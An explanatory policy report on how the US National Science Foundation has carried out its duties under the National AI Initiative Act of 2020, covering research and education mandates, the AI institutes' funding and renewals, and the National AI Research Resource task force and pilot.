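# The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the US National Science Foundation's Mandate

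## What the Act is and what it tells NSF to do

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 is a US law that assigns work on AI research, education and coordination to federal agencies. It became law on 1 January 2021 as Division E of the defense authorization act for fiscal year (FY) 2021, the government budget year that ran from 1 October 2020 to 30 September 2021. The Act places no rules on companies that build or sell AI. It gives much of the work to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the independent agency that funds research and education in nearly every field of science, mostly through grants to universities.

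### How the Act became law

Senator Martin Heinrich introduced an early version, S. 1558, in May 2019. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, introduced a House bill, H.R. 6216, on 12 March 2020. Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican, cosponsored it with four other members, two from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) opens with findings that account for much of what NSF later had to do. It states that researchers in universities and federal laboratories had too little access to data and computing, that federal funding was "largely insufficient" to support large collaborations across disciplines, and that the field was failing to keep its researchers and to support the people who teach the next generation.

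The text changed before enactment. The House bill excluded the Department of Defense from its definition of an agency head, but the final Act does not. The Act also replaced one of the bill's purposes, maximizing the benefits of AI "for all American people", with coordination among civilian agencies, the military and the intelligence services. The bill would have required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to report on computing needs. The Act instead has NSF set up a task force on a shared national AI research resource.

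Congress included the Act in the annual defense bill. President Trump vetoed that bill on 23 December 2020 for reasons unrelated to its AI provisions, chiefly the liability shield for online platforms and the renaming of military bases that honored Confederates. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13.

The Act has five titles. One creates the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a government-wide effort under the President, and the others cover a network of AI research institutes, the Department of Commerce, NSF and the Department of Energy. The Initiative "shall terminate" ten years after 1 January 2021, according to the U.S. Code chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of federal AI requirements, therefore lists the President's duties as ending in January 2031.

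NSF's own duties may not end then, because the sunset clause names only the Initiative. NSF's main duties are in a separate provision, section 5401, which instructs the NSF Director directly and sets an end date only for one pilot program. On a plain reading, the other duties continue until Congress repeals them.

### Authorized money and binding words

Section 5401 authorizes a sum for NSF for each fiscal year from 2021 through 2025. An authorization sets out how much Congress may later provide for a purpose, but NSF could not spend any of the money until Congress supplied it through an appropriations law, which it normally passes each year. Congress was free to supply less than the authorized sum. It can also keep funding a program after its authorization expires, so NSF's programs under the Act did not automatically end with FY 2025.

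An agency can have a legal duty without having the money to perform it. The strength of the duty depends on the wording. "Shall" requires an action, while "may" permits it. The phrase "subject to the availability of funds appropriated for this purpose" makes a requirement binding only if Congress provides the money. A "sense of Congress" is an opinion and is not binding.

Under the Act, the NSF Director "shall establish" the AI research institutes program, but only if funds are available. Section 5401, which covers two little-known faculty fellowship programs, does not contain this condition. On paper, the duty to create the fellowships is therefore firmer than the duty to create the institutes, which became NSF's best-known response to the Act. In practice the difference is smaller, because the Director cannot award grants without funds.

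The table quotes the operative words of each main duty in section 5401 from the U.S. Code, where the section is headed *Artificial intelligence research and education*.

| Duty | Operative words | Deadline or period |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | "shall fund"; "support research" | None |
| Access to computing | "ensure adequate access", by means that "may include" new machines and commercial cloud services | None |
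| Education grants | "shall award grants" | None |
| Fellowships to recruit AI faculty | "shall establish a program" | None |
| Fellowships in technology ethics | "shall establish a program" | None |
| AI centers of excellence for technical education | "shall establish national centers" | None |
| Pilot of fast-reviewed grants | "shall establish"; afterwards "shall assess" and "may continue" | Five years from 1 January 2021 |
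| Report on ethics or risk statements | "shall report to Congress" | Six months after a named study |
| Ethics in the design and review of research | "sense of Congress" | Not a duty |

The missing deadlines make compliance hard to judge, because an agency that must "establish a program" by no particular date is never clearly late. Some smaller items in the section are even looser. NSF is to hold prize competitions "as appropriate" and to "evaluate opportunities" for research with allied countries, and a single internal memo might satisfy the second requirement. Another minor item is quite concrete and requires the Director to let applicants budget for software engineers to help with their research.

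### Research and computing

The Act requires the NSF Director to support research on AI systems, including work that contributes to "trustworthy" systems and work that applies AI to scientific discovery and social problems. NSF can hardly fail to meet this requirement, because the Act sets no minimum level of support and NSF was funding AI research long before 2021.

NSF has acted on both halves of the duty. With Amazon, it ran a program on fairness in AI, which the National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) lists among federal efforts. On the scientific side, it has invited proposals for "potentially transformational applications of AI" in mathematics and the physical sciences. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, the NSF Director's special assistant for AI, testified to two House subcommittees that AI is both a tool for discovery in other fields and a subject of research in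 its own right (*Federal Science Agencies and the Promise of AI in Driving Scientific Discoveries*, 2024). NSF has certainly spent money on this duty, so the useful test is how much it spent.

The computing duty has a similar weakness. NSF must "ensure adequate access" to infrastructure for AI research and education, but Congress did not define "adequate." A university group that waits months for time on a suitable machine might therefore reasonably say that NSF has failed, and NSF could answer that it offers more than it used to. The agency's most visible step is the NAIRR pilot, a trial version of the shared national resource that the task force planned.

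### Education, fellowships and technical centers

The education grants must cover elementary school through postdoctoral training, workforce programs, and informal learning in places such as museums. Congress listed five aims for the grants, including curriculum development, fair access to AI teaching across regions and groups, and awareness of the risks of AI.

NSF has funded work of this kind. It has invited quick proposals on AI in schools, citing a "severe urgent need" for research on using AI in classrooms and teaching students about it. Its graduate traineeships include a program at the University of Texas at Austin in which, according to NSF, computer scientists, roboticists and aerospace engineers work with graduate students on ethical AI. More recently, NSF announced two calls for proposals and a program solicitation on AI education in schools. It described them as carrying out President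 Trump's executive order on AI education for young people and did not mention the 2020 Act in that description. This makes it hard to tell which grants exist because of the Act, but it is not evidence of noncompliance, since section 5401 calls for grants with certain purposes and does not require NSF to cite it.

The fellowships are more specific, so it should be easier to tell whether they exist. The recruitment program is to pay universities to hire tenured or tenure-track faculty in AI and related fields, technology ethics included, and to cover a new professor's academic-year salary and benefits for up to three years. Congress restricted it to certain institutions:

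- historically Black colleges and universities, tribal colleges and other minority-serving institutions;
- doctoral universities with a "high level of research activity" under the Carnegie Classification, the standard American scheme for sorting universities;
- institutions in states that qualify for an NSF program for places that win relatively little federal research money.

The Carnegie scheme has long had a "very high" category above the "high" one. The wording therefore seems to leave out many of the richest research universities, which are already the best able to compete for AI faculty.

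The technology ethics program offers fellowships to existing professors in the social and behavioral sciences, ethics, law and related fields. A fellowship can pay up to a year's salary while the professor takes courses in AI, starts projects with AI researchers and mentors students who work on technology ethics.

Searches turn up no NSF program under the name of either fellowship, which is a reason to doubt that NSF set them up as Congress described them, but not proof. NSF may have pursued the same ends inside broader programs, and there are two plausible candidates. NSF's *Creating a diverse and inclusive AI research community* announced seven awards under a program called ExpandAI, for AI research and education at minority-serving institutions and historically Black colleges. ExpandAI shares some of the recruitment program's intended institutions, but its stated aim is to build capacity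 and partnerships, while the statute provides for spending on professors' salaries. For technology ethics, NSF has made awards for responsible technology design, including one to Vanderbilt University for a generative AI system to train emergency dispatchers and one to Virginia Tech on ethical and explainable AI assessments of ergonomic risk. These grants fund projects, so they would not suit a law professor who wanted a year to learn machine learning.

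GAO's 2025 survey also does not show whether NSF created the faculty fellowships. Its summary of NSF's current requirements covers the institutes and a federal scholarship program but omits the fellowships. GAO included only requirements with government-wide scope or implications, so it would have omitted the fellowships either way.

The AI centers of excellence are part of an existing NSF program for technical education, much of which takes place at two-year colleges. The centers may write and test curricula, develop AI certifications for two-year programs, and study how working adults retrain. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted down an amendment to another bill that would have allowed up to eight AI centers of excellence at community colleges and career-technical schools. At the same meeting, the committee rejected an amendment to write ExpandAI into law. Neither vote changed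 NSF's duty under the 2020 Act, and the defeat of the centers amendment does not show what NSF has funded under that duty.

### The pilot of fast-reviewed grants

NSF normally sends proposals to outside experts, which takes months. Congress wanted NSF to test a faster process for "rapidly evolving, high priority topics". Applicants would submit short project descriptions, and NSF's own staff would review them, adding a sped-up external review if useful. AI had to be the first topic, and the Director could add others that were changing fast and mattered greatly to the economy and national security.

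NSF already had similar grants before the Act. Its RAPID grants are for urgent research and its EAGER grants are for early, untested ideas, and staff can approve short proposals for either without outside reviewers. NSF has used both for AI. The call on AI in schools was a RAPID call, and the one for the physical sciences offered EAGER grants of up to $300,000 for up to two years. But Congress asked for a pilot "to assess the feasibility and advisability" of such grants, and using existing types of grant for AI does not assess either.

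A search turns up no NSF page that names the statutory pilot, and no assessment of it since the five years ended in January 2026. The lack of a public assessment is only weak evidence that NSF didn't do one. The Director "shall assess" the pilot, but the law sets no deadline and does not require NSF to publish the assessment or send it to Congress. NSF could have assessed the pilot internally, in which case Congress would have learned little from it. If the Director finds fast grants both feasible and advisable, NSF may continue the program, and it could presumably keep making RAPID and EAGER grants either way.

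### The report on ethics and risk statements

Section 5401 set a fixed deadline for only one document. Congress had noted with approval that NSF was paying the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, for a study of how to govern computing research. Within six months of the study's publication, the Director had to report to Congress on options for requiring an ethics or risk statement in some or all applications for NSF research funding, but NSF did not have to adopt any of the options.

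The study was *Fostering Responsible Computing Research*, and the National Academies acknowledge the NSF grant that supported it. A notice by Clifford Lynch, director of the Coalition for Networked Information, mentions a release webinar on 2 May 2022, so NSF's report was due around the start of November that year.

A search does not turn up the report, but NSF may well have delivered it, since agencies send Congress many reports that they never post. The 2020 Act had asked for options, but Congress more or less settled on one without waiting for the report. In late July 2022, about three months before the deadline, it passed the CHIPS and Science Act, whose section 10343 directs NSF to build ethical, social, safety and security considerations into its review of proposals. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *The Public Health and Welfare*, a private copy of the statute, applicants can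 describe foreseeable risks to society and how they would reduce them, or state that none are apparent. NSF is to consult on which risks count as readily foreseeable.

NSF was still consulting two years later. Its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), dated 9 September, asked the public seven questions. One was how NSF could work such considerations into its instructions to applicants and its merit review, and what problems might follow. The 2022 report was meant to answer a similar question, so even if NSF sent it, the report had not settled the agency's approach.

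Proposals for AI institutes already had to include an ethics plan, which the National Academies describe as a statement of policies on ethics training, responsible conduct of research and intellectual property. Such a plan deals mostly with researchers' behavior, while the kind of risk statement Congress had in mind would cover how their results might affect other people.

### What the Act says about safety

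The best-known safety language in section 5401 is in the 2020 Act's sense of Congress, which is not binding. Congress wrote that AI and some other new fields carry "potential ethical, social, safety, and security risks", and that people may be able to spot these while the work is still basic research. It added that considering these risks while designing and reviewing research "may help mitigate potential harms before they happen". Congress carried most of this language into the 2022 law but changed "risks" to "implications" and dropped the mention of AI.

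The Act's binding provisions are less detailed. The research that NSF must support includes fields that contribute to "trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", and its education grants must raise awareness of safety and other risks. The Act's definitions do not include "trustworthy", so work on fairness, privacy, reliability or keeping very capable systems under human control could all qualify, and NSF may choose among them.

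The Act is more specific about trustworthy AI in its title on the Department of Energy, which lists explainability, methods for finding and reducing bias, and "safety and robustness, including assurance, verification, validation, security, and control". The NSF section has no such list, although Congress authorized several times as much money for it.

The Act does not reserve any money for safety research at NSF. It authorizes a single amount each year for everything in section 5401, from basic research to school curricula, so NSF could have spent very little on AI safety without breaking the Act. Someone who thinks NSF should have spent more can criticize the Act, and perhaps NSF's priorities, but has a weak case that NSF disobeyed the law.

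### Whether the law has changed

The official text of section 5401, in a file the Government Publishing Office signed in August 2025, lists only the original 2021 enactment as its source and shows no amendments. Two passages are marked "Omitted" only because they amended other statutes.

A bill now in Congress, H.R. 5351, the NSF AI Education Act, would change the section. The House Science Committee approved it by 33 votes to 0. *Fong AI Education Bill Passes Committee* (2026), from Vince Fong's office, dates the vote to a week in late June. The text before the committee, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5351* (2026), would keep both faculty fellowships and add scholarships for students, professional training for teachers and research on AI in classrooms. It would also authorize money for FY 2027 through FY 2031.

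That text uses "may" for almost every new program. NSF "may support" scholarships, "may award" fellowships to school staff and "may establish" a pilot of regional groups of educators. In 2020 Congress had said that NSF "shall" create fellowships. Using "may" would give NSF more freedom, but it would also make it harder to fault the agency for programs it never creates. After the committee vote, the office of Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said it hoped the House would take up the bill and nine others before the end of the Congress. A news search found no report of a floor vote since then.

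## National AI Research Institutes: what the law requires and what was funded

NSF began its AI institutes program in FY 2019 and announced the first seven AI Institutes in August 2020. The institutes are research centers with many partners and five-year grants. NSF funded five of the first seven, and the Department of Agriculture funded two. The Act became law about four months after the announcement and required the NSF Director to "establish a program", although NSF already had one. The institutes therefore show that NSF does what section 5201 requires, but they are weak evidence that the Act changed what NSF did.

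### What section 5201 added

Section 5201 wrote the program into law and defined what counts as an institute. It allows the head of any federal agency to fund institutes, but doesn't set how many to fund or how much to spend. One clause forbids giving "funds authorized in this subchapter" to institutes abroad, although the subchapter authorizes no amount. Congress left the size of the program to yearly appropriations, so NSF could comply with the law with a much smaller network than the present one.

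To count as an institute under the U.S. Code, a center must meet these conditions:

1. It focuses either on one economic or social sector, such as health, agriculture or energy, or on a cross-cutting challenge for AI, such as trustworthiness or foundational science. A sector institute must include a component on the "ethical, societal, safety, and security implications" of using AI in that sector.
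2. It requires partnership among public and private organizations.
3. It has the potential to turn its research into applications and products, where the topic allows.
4. It supports interdisciplinary research across several universities and other organizations.
5. It supports interdisciplinary education, including new curricula, research experience for students and professional development for faculty.
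6. It supports the growth of the US AI workforce, "including increasing participation of historically underrepresented communities".

The funding agency must hold a competition with peer reviewers from the public and private sectors, and make sure a new institute does not needlessly duplicate another. The first award lasts five years, and the agency may then grant further five-year periods after a merit review. Every awardee and subawardee must be based in the United States.

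Only institutes that focus on a particular sector must include a safety component. A center for the mathematics of machine learning can qualify without one, even though its results might be used in every sector. The ethics plan that NSF requires in proposals only partly fills this gap.

FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* reports that the second Trump administration has barred NSF from funding work at odds with its agenda, including research related to diversity, equity and inclusion. But under the law's workforce condition, an institute that did nothing to widen participation would not meet the statutory definition. NSF can probably satisfy both the administration and the law with outreach to rural areas or community colleges, depending on how it interprets "historically underrepresented".

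### Two institutes on trustworthy AI

The AI Institute for Research on Trustworthy AI in Weather, Climate, and Coastal Oceanography (AI2ES), led by the University of Oklahoma, shows how the Act's test works. It received about $20 million from NSF over five years. NSF chose it before the Act existed, so the test did not bind the original award, but AI2ES would have passed comfortably.

The institute's sector is the environment. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024), the yearly report the Act requires, describes research on how AI turns raw weather data into guidance and on how scientists can tell the public how accurate that guidance is. This covers societal and safety implications reasonably well, but the description does not mention security, which the Act also lists.

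The partners, all in the United States, include six other universities, a two-year college in Texas, and the nonprofit University Corporation for Atmospheric Research, which manages the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). NCAR describes the award as the result of a national competition.

An AI2ES model predicts when sudden cold in the water off Corpus Christi will make sea turtles stop moving and float to the surface, where boats hit them. The forecasts allow officials to close the bay and rescuers to collect the turtles. The institute's director, Amy McGovern, said in *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project* (Riddle, 2025) that they also save hundreds of thousands of dollars by shortening the closures.

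The institute offered training certificates in AI. At Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi alone, the grant supported roughly 50 students, including ten from a community college where the institute had recruited directly. Philippe Tissot, who helped lead the institute there, said the students gave over 100 presentations as first authors and won 14 awards.

TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, qualifies because it focuses on a cross-cutting challenge. The University of Maryland leads it with Cornell, George Washington and Morgan State universities, and NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fund it. Its researchers study what trust in AI looks like, whether existing technical fixes can be trusted, and which policies could sustain trust. They use methods such as participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help to shape it.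 Two of the four universities are public and two are private, which arguably meets the partnership condition without any company taking part.

### How the network grew

The usual award is up to $20 million over five years. NSF's second round was the largest, and UC San Diego's *NSF makes $20 Million investment in Optimization-focused AI Research Institute* puts it at $220 million for 11 institutes.

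| Year | New institutes | Of these, funded by Agriculture | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 2021 | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| 2023 | 7 | 1 | 25 |
| 2024 | 2 | 0 | 27 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 29 |

Money from outside NSF became more important over time. For the 2023 round, NSF brought in partners including the Departments of Defense, Education and Homeland Security, as well as IBM. The two 2024 institutes both study astronomy and carry the names of NSF and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science.

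The Association of American Universities still uses the figure of 29 institutes in *The NSF Drives Innovation and Keeps America Competitive*, a brief that asks Congress for $9.9 billion for NSF in FY 2027. That figure counts every institute that agencies have ever founded. The total reaches 29 only if it includes AI2ES, which lost its funding in 2025, so fewer institutes are operating now.

The latest round came on 29 July 2025, when NSF, Capital One and Intel announced $100 million for five institutes and a central hub. Two of the five institutes were new, according to the hub, NSF AIVO (2025). Brown University leads ARIA, which works on AI assistants that adapt to their users, and Cornell leads the AI-Materials Institute, which works on discovering new materials. The other three awards renewed institutes from 2020. NSF published only the total for all six awards and did not say how much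 came from the companies.

Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, reported in a September 2026 post, *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die*, that no new competition has followed. The post wrongly places a 2021 institute among the first seven, so its details need some caution. NSF's last call for proposals covered FY 2024 and FY 2025, and its program page listed no upcoming deadline. NSF does plan to continue, and in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) it promises new investments in AI for science and in work that combines AI with quantum research.

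### Which institutes survived their first five years

NSF has renewed four of the five institutes it funded in 2020 for a second term. It renewed three in its July 2025 round: the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning in Texas, the Institute for Student-AI Teaming in Colorado, and the Molecule Maker Lab Institute in Illinois. It renewed the fourth, the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), which studies AI and physics, in 2026. MIT News reported in June that NSF would raise IAIFI's yearly funding from $4 million to $4.98 million, for a total of nearly $25 million over the new term.

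The status of the Department of Agriculture's two institutes from 2020 is less clear. Each had $8 million in FY 2023, nothing planned for FY 2024 and nothing requested for FY 2025. That could mean they were closing, or that the department had finished paying their five-year awards early.

At least two of the nine institutes that NSF funded in 2021 will also continue until 2031. AI4OPT, which combines AI with mathematical optimization, received $20 million (Tang, 2026, *NSF Awards $20M to USC and Collaborators to Renew AI Institute*). AI-ALOE, the institute for adult learning and online education, received $18.4 million (Johnson, 2026, *$18.4M NSF Renewal Expands AI-ALOE's Mission*).

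NSF told McGovern by email in June 2025 that it would not renew the grant for AI2ES, which had been expecting another $20 million. NSF gave the institute a year to spend what remained of the first award.

The law left NSF free to refuse, because an agency head "may grant" an extension and no institute has a right to one. The reason for the refusal is more troubling, because the Act makes extensions depend on merit review, and the White House budget office objected to the institute's subject. It told Riddle that the program "wasted taxpayer funds to place climate change hysteria in AI models". If that objection decided the case, NSF went against the purpose of section 5201, though perhaps not its wording, since the section requires merit review to grant an extension but not to refuse one.

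But it may not have decided the case. NSF gave no reason of its own. Kevin Johnson, a program officer who had recently left the agency, did not know why it had cut AI2ES but thought the decision looked like preparation for a smaller budget. The President had proposed to cut NSF by more than half, and Johnson said the threat had already changed decisions in his division. His explanation is plausible, but NSF still funded two new institutes that summer, so a tight budget does not explain why it cut AI2ES in particular.

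### The network that the Act named

Section 5201 also requires the Director to set up an "Artificial Intelligence Leadership Network" to coordinate research and other activities that cut across the institutes. NSF's AI Institutes Virtual Organization (AIVO), led by the University of California, Davis, does much of this. AIVO began as a pilot in 2022, when there were 18 institutes, and received its own award in the July 2025 round.

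AIVO runs an annual conference and workshops, connects researchers at different institutes, helps outside partners find them and publicizes their work. The Act calls for coordination of research, which goes further than any of these activities. Introducing researchers to each other does not necessarily stop two institutes from building the same tool. Still, the Act gives the network no budget, powers or deadline, and few people would call NSF noncompliant for choosing a different name.

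### The yearly money

NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research across agencies, publishes each agency's spending on the institutes, in millions of dollars.

| Agency | FY 2023 actual | FY 2024 enacted | FY 2025 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 64.4 | 52.3 | 61.9 |
| Agriculture | 40.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Defense | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| NIST | 4.7 | 1.3 | None listed |
| Education | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
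| Total | 118.5 | 69.0 | 72.3 |

Total funding for the institutes fell by $49.5 million in FY 2024. About two-thirds of the drop came from the Department of Agriculture, which had given each of its five institutes $8 million in FY 2023 and planned to give only two of them $4 million each the next year. Because payments are so uneven, a single year's total is a poor guide to how the network is doing.

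NSF's share fell by $12.1 million, or about 19 percent. At $20 million each over five years, the 20 institutes outside Agriculture's five would cost roughly $80 million a year. NSF, Defense, NIST and Education together provided $78.5 million in FY 2023 but only $61 million in FY 2024. The shortfall does not prove that any institute was underfunded, because companies and the Department of Homeland Security pay for part of some institutes, and NSF may have paid some of the money early.

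The last figure in the table is the amount requested for FY 2025, not the amount agencies spent. For FY 2027, NSF expects to spend over $200 million across its nine center programs, one of which is the AI institutes.

### What the institutes have produced

The Act requires an annual report to Congress on the institutes but no evaluation of them. The report is due within 90 days of the President's budget request. The President sent the FY 2025 request to Congress in March 2024, so the report was due in June, but it is dated November.

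It is also of little use for judging results, because most entries describe what an institute "will" do, even for institutes that had been running for four years. The IAIFI entry, for example, states that the institute "will work to build AI methods that incorporate basic physics principles" and lists no findings. The National Science and Technology Council gives yearly funding amounts for each Agriculture institute, but for the others it refers readers to NSF's award database.

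According to NSF's budget request, the 22 institutes it supported in 2025 involved 334 academic institutions and 521 other partners, and drew an estimated $41 million from sources other than NSF. NSF's 18 engineering research centers drew $99 million from such sources. The request lists the number of participants for every other center program in the same table but omits it for the AI institutes, because NSF lacks the metrics to count participants accurately in institutes so large and complex. The omission matters because training people is one of the purposes for which Congress defined the institutes. AIVO's director, Steve Brown, has said that all 29 institutes together have about 1,000 research staff, including students.

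IAIFI reports over 300 peer-reviewed papers and over 200 software packages. The Colorado institute built two AI partners that help groups of pupils discuss problems. NSF says these partners and new lessons on AI have helped over 6,000 middle-school pupils and educators. These figures measure activity and reach, not whether the pupils learned more.

NSF's announcement describes the Texas institute's work on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, as a "key technology behind major Google products", and then names Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. Those models come from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, not Google. The research may well have influenced all of these companies, but readers can't tell from the announcement how much.

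### Is the institute a good way to spend the money?

Supporters of large institutes argue that they produce work that small grants cannot. McGovern told FedScoop that AI2ES had people "working together that wouldn't normally work together", and that awards to one or two researchers would not have the same effect. Alan Gerard, a retired federal meteorologist who was not involved in the project, said that research of this kind takes a long time to start and that another group could not quickly replace it.

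The same facts show a weakness in the model, because a single refusal can undo a team that takes years to assemble and depends on one grant. McGovern said that the decision "destroys AI2ES". NSF replied that early institutes were reaching the end of their "planned award periods" and that further awards remained possible if Congress supplied the money. The first point is fair, since the law provides for five-year awards. But NSF did not explain its choice, so the other institutes cannot learn much from it.

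Large grants also tend to go to large universities. Tissot said that Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi was the only university in the second tier of research universities to help lead one of the first seven institutes. Subawards spread the money more widely, judging by the 334 academic institutions, but they do not give smaller universities control of the research agenda. Section 5201 does not require regional or institutional balance among the leaders, so NSF would have to choose to correct any imbalance.

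## The National AI Research Resource: the task force and what followed

An AI Institute may spend its grant on computing for its own research, but most American researchers do not belong to one. Section 5106 of the Act addressed this wider group by requiring a plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The U.S. Code defines the NAIRR as a system that gives researchers and students "access to compute resources" along with AI-ready data sets, teaching tools and technical help.

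In Section 5106, Congress ordered only a plan for the NAIRR. It did not create the NAIRR, assign any agency to build it or authorize money for it. NSF could have complied fully even if the task force had concluded that a NAIRR was a bad idea.

### The task force and its deadlines

The Act required the NSF Director to set up a task force of 12 experts in coordination with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Government, universities and private organizations each supplied four members, and the heads of NSF and the White House office, or their designees, served as co-chairs. The task force had to investigate the "feasibility and advisability" of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and write a roadmap for it. Required topics included the resource's ownership, governance and funding, barriers to researchers' use of high-quality government data, and requirements for security,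 privacy and civil rights.

| Step | Deadline under the Act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of members | 1 May 2021 (120 days after enactment) | 10 June 2021, 40 days late |
| Interim report | 10 June 2022 (12 months after the appointments) | 25 May 2022, 16 days early |
| Final report | 25 November 2022 (six months after the interim report) | 24 January 2023, 60 days late |

The first date is the launch of the NAIRR Task Force, as given in its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). The other two are release dates, from the White House's *Bridging the Resource Divide for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022) and *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023). The delays were minor, and the White House expected the second. In May 2022 it projected that the final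 report would come at the end of the year, about a month after the legal deadline.

The task force held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts. Its members included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the head of the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and a vice president of Google's cloud business. The law ended the task force 90 days after its final report, so NSF has had no remaining duties under section 5106 since April 2023.

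### What the task force proposed

The NAIRR Task Force found a NAIRR both feasible and advisable. The aim was to "strengthen and democratize" American AI research while protecting privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, as the task force had set out in its interim report (NAIRR Task Force, 2022).

The task force wanted several agencies to share control of the NAIRR. One agency, the administrative home, would pay an independent organization to run it from day to day, and a majority of members chose NSF for that role. A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the direction, and those agencies would also fund the supercomputer centers, cloud services and data collections that researchers would use. The task force reasoned that a NAIRR inside a single agency would follow that agency's mission and neglect researchers whom other agencies fund. But the design is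 complicated, with four advisory bodies and an outside evaluator, and it would have required Congress to fund several agencies at once.

Researchers would reach everything through one portal. They could choose among ordinary clusters, supercomputers and commercial clouds. At least one machine was to be able to train a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns from data. The initial goal was 48 to 60 million hours on computers with four graphics processors each. That would be enough to give 50,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours each, or to give 25,000 people 1,000 hours each and let up to 40 teams a year work at the scale of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Capacity was to triple by about the end of the second year.

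Data would be in two zones. NAIRR-Open would be easy to access and would serve ordinary research and classrooms. NAIRR-Secure would hold sensitive material such as health records and confidential government data. The task force expected the open zone to be ready first because sensitive data raises legal questions that take longer to settle.

The main users would be researchers, teachers and students at American universities, nonprofits and government agencies, along with small companies that hold certain federal research grants. Other companies would get limited access, for research in the public interest. A teacher could ask for about $1,000 of computing for a class and hear back within two weeks. Large projects would go to panels of expert reviewers that met quarterly.

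For security, the task force adopted a framework called the Five Safes. The operator would approve projects, train and monitor the people working on them, control the computing environment, protect the data and check what left the system. Every user would take yearly training on privacy and civil rights. The operator would quarantine data sets with legal or ethical problems and archive retired ones so that researchers could study their biases. These safeguards mostly protect data and the people it describes. The task force paid much less attention to the risk that someone would use public computing to build a harmful model, although it listed AI safety among the fields that wider access would help.

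### The $2.6 billion estimate

The task force put the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years.

| Part of the budget | Six-year cost |
|---|---|
| Computing, data, software and training from outside providers | $2.25 billion |
| The organization that runs the NAIRR | $370 million |
| Independent evaluation | $30 million |

The parts add up to $2.65 billion, so the headline figure is rounded down slightly. Spending would continue after six years. The task force assumed that each provider's equipment would last six years and that agencies would make a new $750 million investment every two years to keep the NAIRR up to date.

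The task force based its estimate on one agency's spending on advanced computing between FY 2016 and FY 2021, and allowed for demand that the agency had not met. It calculated that just over $1 billion would have served about 19,000 users, or roughly $53 million per thousand. At that rate, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 people, but the task force wanted the full NAIRR to support 150,000. The money would stretch that far only if computing became much cheaper or most users needed much less of it. Prices do fall, and students need less computing than professors, but the task force assumed that an average NAIRR user would need about as much as a typical user of existing systems. Its estimate therefore looks low for what it hoped to provide.

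### The pilot

In 2023 the task force asked Congress to authorize and fund the NAIRR and drafted a bill, but Congress did not pass one. The task force had also offered a quicker option, a pilot that could start while agencies built the full resource. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot, and NSF did so in January 2024.

President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the pilot continued, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. NSF probably never needed the order to run the pilot, because section 5401 already required it to ensure access to computing. But the order gave NSF a specific duty and a deadline. Without it, NSF can still run a NAIRR, but no law clearly requires it to.

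The pilot depends on what its partners contribute. CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* reports 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners. The private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive, 2026). The President's budget for FY 2025 requested $30 million for the pilot, about 7 percent of the $440 million that the task force had budgeted for a normal year. Donated computing makes up some of the difference, but donated cloud credits are hard to compare with a government-controlled supercomputer.

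By September 2025, the pilot had connected more than 400 research teams with computing, data, software or models. A year later, NSF reported over 800 research projects and "thousands of innovators and students". Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, gives a figure of about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. The pilot has grown fast but remains far smaller than the service for 50,000 people that the task force wanted at the start.

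Projects have covered agriculture, drug discovery, cybersecurity and education. AI safety work is clearly eligible, since the NAIRR's stated goals include advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust". But NSF does not break down its 800 projects by subject, so it is hard to tell how many concern safety.

NSF also says the pilot demonstrated demand for a national resource, but it doesn't give the number of applications, the share it turned down or the amount of computing that applicants requested. The number of projects shows only how much demand NSF met. The case for a bigger NAIRR would be much stronger if NSF had to refuse most good proposals than if it could satisfy nearly everyone.

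### From pilot to operations center

NSF had planned a two-year pilot, ending in January 2026. In September 2025 it began looking for an organization to run a more lasting resource. Its call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), set a deadline of 4 February 2026.

On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won the award to run the NAIRR Operations Center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. NSF is paying $35 million over five years. The operations center will build a national portal, coordinate the providers, train and support users, and move the useful parts of the pilot into a permanent service. It also plans a forum where users can report problems. The two centers' universities each had a professor or director on the 2021 task force, which is unsurprising because the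 field has few large academic computing centers.

The operations center is the closest thing so far to the independent operator that the task force proposed, but its budget is much smaller. It will receive an average of $7 million a year, while the task force thought the operator would need $55 million to $65 million. A listing of the competition by GrantExec, a grants database, states that the award covers operations and coordination but not research or infrastructure purchases, so it would not pay for computers.

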